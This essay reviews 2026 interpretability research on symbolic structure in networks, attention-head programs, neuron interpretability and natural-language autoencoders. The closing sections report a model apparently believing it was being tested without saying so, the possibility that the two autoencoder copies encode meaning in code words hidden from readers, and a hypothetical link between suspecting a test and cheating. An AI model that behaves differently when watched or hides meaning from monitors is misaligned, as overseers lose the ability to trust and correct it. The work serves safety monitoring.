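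Experts seem to like logical explanations. Borgwardt and colleagues study ontologies, which are collections of logical statements about a subject. An ontology might list only vegetarian ingredients for a pizza margherita, but this doesn't prove that the pizza is vegetarian, because nothing rules out further ingredients. One kind of explanation gives a counterexample, such as a margherita with ham. Another identifies a statement that would complete the proof if added, such as "it has no other ingredients".

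In interviews with 18 regular users of ontology software, 16 preferred the missing statement to no explanation, and 15 preferred the counterexample to none. But people also preferred English text in the capture-the-flag experiment, and it didn't make them more accurate. Borgwardt and colleagues measured performance in a separate study of 63 computer science students. The average scores out of 24 were 21.2 without explanations, 21.5 with counterexamples and 20.8 with missing statements. The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference, and the study had fewer than half the participants it needed.

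Logic can be useful without being readable to everyone, but an expert's reading is not a reliable enough check on its own. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software search for borderline cases, in which a robot only just satisfies its specification, and show them to the person in charge. That person would then have to recognise a bad plan, which is much easier than working out from a formula that the formula allows one.

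## Do trained networks already contain symbolic structure?

Most networks in use were not designed to be readable, but training might still give them symbolic structure because some tasks seem to need it. For example, a language model that treats "if P, then Q" differently from "if Q, then P" must somehow store which statement is the condition, although nobody programmed it to. In 2026, several groups looked for such structure in ordinary networks and tested some of what they found by putting it back into the network.

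### Symbols in a list of numbers

At each layer of a language model, every token has a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers often treat this vector as a sum of vectors that each stand for a concept. But a sum doesn't depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a solution that co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in 1987, which pairs each symbol, called a filler, with a role that gives its position.

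Suppose 2 stands for P and 5 for Q. Plain addition gives 7 for both "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Now let the pair (1, 0) stand for the role of condition and (0, 1) for the role of consequence. Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives

2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)

for "if P, then Q", and (5, 2) for "if Q, then P". If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the two statements become (7, −3) and (7, 3). Nobody would spot P and Q in those numbers, but simple arithmetic can recover them. A network's vectors could hide symbols in the same way.

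In the full equation, fillers (f) and roles (r) are vectors too:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result in a fixed way.

McCoy and colleagues chose fillers and roles for each task and trained the equation to match a network's vectors. They then gave the network the equation's vectors in place of its own and checked whether its answers were still correct. They started with small networks that reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, at least 99.98% of the answers were correct in each of the ten networks. Roles that gave only the position from the left did badly, and so did using the same role for every letter. But using the same role for every letter worked well for networks that sort letters into alphabetical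 order, where the original order doesn't matter. So the equation doesn't work with every choice of roles, and the roles that work make sense for the task.

The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the task's input at all 25 layers, except those for wording that was the same every time. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by an average of 2.36 percentage points.

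Because the equation is a sum, the researchers could also subtract one symbol and add another, then see whether the model behaved as if its input had changed.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4", so the answer becomes −34 instead of −14 | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in Python code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject | 98.0% |
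| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently complex map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. McCoy and colleagues' equation is much more restricted than such a map, and it also passed a test on combinations absent from its training data. For example, they trained it on lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If a network stored each combination separately, the equation could at best guess where the unfamiliar letters go, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the equation did much better than such guessing when several combinations were new.

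### What the equation leaves out

These results make it likely that GPT-OSS stores symbols in roles during these tasks, but they reveal much less about how it reasons with them. In one syllogism, the premises were "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and the answer was "No gamblers are polite agents". The equation describes how the model stores "gamblers" as part of the second premise, but not how it gets from the premises to the answer. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

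People also had to supply the roles, and the best ones were specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". Each layer needed its own trained version of the equation. This is practical for a syllogism, where logicians already know the parts, but it would be much harder for an open-ended conversation.

The comparison also measures accuracy rather than fidelity. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, and the equation's vectors could produce a similar score with different mistakes. The edits are better evidence of fidelity because each one tests a specific predicted change in the answer.

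In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues studied the vectors that seven language models produce for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The network got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the equation's imitations of those vectors. The researchers conclude that language models only approximate a symbolic structure and that the equation gives a cleaner version of it.

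They add that the differences may be more than noise, and could help models combine strict rules with the vaguer, statistical side of language. If so, the equation is easier to read partly because it omits something the model uses.

### Python programs for attention heads

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on, and the weights determine how much information it takes from each. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict these weights from the text alone. The language model received a summary of a head's weights on sample sentences, wrote a program, and revised it once after seeing the program's best and worst predictions.

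They scored the programs by overlap, much as other researchers do when they name the filters in an image network:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, while the program gives all its weight to the first. The smaller of the two weights at each token add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

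On simple stories, the programs reached a median overlap as high as 70% for the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was harder to imitate. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For GPT-2, the average overlap is 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix. The number of programs is under 1,000 for the first three models in the abstract, but 1,664 for all four, one per head, in the methods section.

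For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the programs that fit well put most of the weight on the first token, a pattern that many heads share. These programs are easy to read but not very informative.

To test whether the programs can do what the heads do, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with programs in place of the learned weights, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a 16% rise would bring it to 11.6.

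A model may barely need some of its heads, so replacing heads with programs also has to be compared with simply deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them did. In TinyLlama, the two methods had the same effect on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted.

On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before when programs replaced 30–40% of their heads. But GPT-2 did almost equally well on these questions when Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead, until about half were gone. They conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do, which is too strong because a program can replace a dispensable head without capturing much of what it does.

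The programs also replace only the attention weights. A program might predict that a head links "it" to "dog", but the head's other learned numbers still determine what information passes between the two words.

### What does a 16% rise in perplexity mean?

Three quarters of the heads, and all the neurons between the attention layers, are as hard to follow as before, so a 16% rise doesn't mean that the programs explain the other 84% of the model. Even for the replaced heads, it isn't obvious whether 16% is a small loss.

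Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measures such losses by how much training a model would need to reach the same performance. His example is sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activity in terms of a few readable features at a time. Inserting one into a single layer usually reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The damage looks small on the usual scale because improvements get harder as a model gets better. Bushnaq points out that an increase in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

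In reply, the researcher Neel Nanda agreed in principle but said the conversion is difficult because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. Hayes and colleagues don't attempt the conversion for their programs, so their 16% could be a minor loss or a large part of what the model learned late in training.

Perplexity is also an average over many tokens. If the programs failed only when someone asked for help with a fraud, the average would hardly change, even though a safety researcher might care mostly about that failure. Hayes and colleagues can fairly claim to have approximated where certain heads attend, but to explain the model they would also need to account for the rest of the computation and for rare inputs.

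### A transformer built for extraction

Earlier programs of this kind described smaller networks or simpler behaviour. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described neurons with logical combinations of concepts, searching through simple formulas for the one that best matched when a neuron was active. A formula such as "(river or lake) and not boat" can include an exception that a single label would miss. In 2024, a system called MIPS extracted Python code from small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. It first approximated each network's internal states with a finite number of states, so it couldn't handle continuous quantities.

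*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer designed to be easier to turn into code. Each attention head can blend several values at the start of training, but the training procedure gradually forces it to copy one value from one position. Small subnetworks do the arithmetic, usually with only two inputs each. The network stores every result as a separate variable instead of adding it to a shared vector.

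After training, the researchers test whether each head always attends a fixed number of places back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. A separate program searches for a formula that fits each subnetwork. The researchers then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its definition until only the inputs remain. McCulloch and Pitts used the same kind of substitution for their nets of on/off neurons.

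One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contained lines such as "((V1 − 0.41) × ((V0 − 0.41) × 3.57)) − 0.61", which hardly anyone would recognise. After algebraic simplification and rounding, the whole program became

output = x + y − 2xy

This gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs were completely accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also approximated five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS couldn't attempt. The worst failures were dividing by three (67% accuracy) and a physics problem about magnetism (2%). Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules ordinary arithmetic can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the results cover only problems that suit the method.

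They also showed that a network can learn different programs for the same task. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used its arithmetic subnetworks. When the researchers removed those, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number. Someone who knew only the inputs and outputs could not tell which program a network was using.

All these models are small, and Zhang and colleagues say they gave up some of what a transformer can compute to make theirs interpretable. Their results support designing networks for extraction more than searching existing ones for short programs.

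### Does each neuron have one job?

Single neurons are the obvious candidates for atoms in formulas about an existing language model. Many researchers had given up on them because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. This is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

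Cammarata's informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

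Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. In many cases, the seemingly unrelated patterns a neuron detected had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

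One neuron makes a model more likely to predict the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron is easy to understand but awkward to use as an atom in a logical formula. A formula for when it is active might be "password cracker or Gospel author", but its effect is to change a word's probability, and that change is neither true nor false.

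Atoms also need a cut-off between true and false. Cammarata warns that the share of neurons with one job depends on how much weak activity one counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so "Trump" is a good name for the atom only if the cut-off is high enough to exclude these weak responses.

Other researchers' doubts are partly about how many neurons an explanation would need. inneratom-ai found that this number rises with a model's size and is about 286,000 per token for the largest Gemma 3 model. Some models sort tokens into groups and use different neurons for each group. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, so for now the disagreement is mostly about whether neurons with clear functions would make a whole model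 understandable.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the shared vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors argues that if neurons overlapped as well, there would be too much interference. This view fits the results of McCoy and colleagues, whose edits to GPT-OSS change every number in such a vector. If it is correct, researchers can't read the whole model neuron by neuron, even if every neuron has a clear function.

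Neurons can be useful even if the dispute remains unresolved. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Translating activity into words

Some of the researchers with the best access to large models have become less interested in explaining them completely. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, but this has proved difficult, so it now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The work has also become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*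 (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Lindsey reports more progress with translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, though the resulting monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. One method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), starts with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

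Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They had to confirm these findings with other methods because training does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could use "nurse" as a code for "works at night" and still rebuild the vector perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that the descriptions became more informative during training.

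Suppose a description reads "suspects this is a test". Turning those words into an atom adds nothing, because the doubt is about whether they fit the activity. A formula could add something if it connected the description to what the model does:

if suspects-test, then not cheats

This entails that whenever the model cheats, it doesn't suspect a test. A program could search thousands of recorded runs for a counterexample, and a single one would refute the formula. It is much less clear what would refute a sentence such as "the model tends to behave well when it thinks someone is watching". English can be made just as precise, but that takes most of the work of writing the formula.

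The formula would make a precise claim about the model, but it would probably have exceptions. Researchers might have to weaken it to a nonmonotonic conditional, "if suspects-test, then normally not cheats". One counterexample wouldn't refute that, so they would also have to say how many exceptions "normally" allows. The attention programs similarly make definite predictions that are partly wrong. Zhang and colleagues got formulas that were both definite and accurate on most of their tasks, but they had built the network to make this possible.

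Text descriptions can have testable consequences too. A researcher could change "a test" to "a real user" in a description, have the second copy turn it back into a vector, and see whether the model behaves differently. That would test one description of one moment, whereas a formula covers every run in which its condition holds. Researchers can also combine formulas to derive untested predictions.
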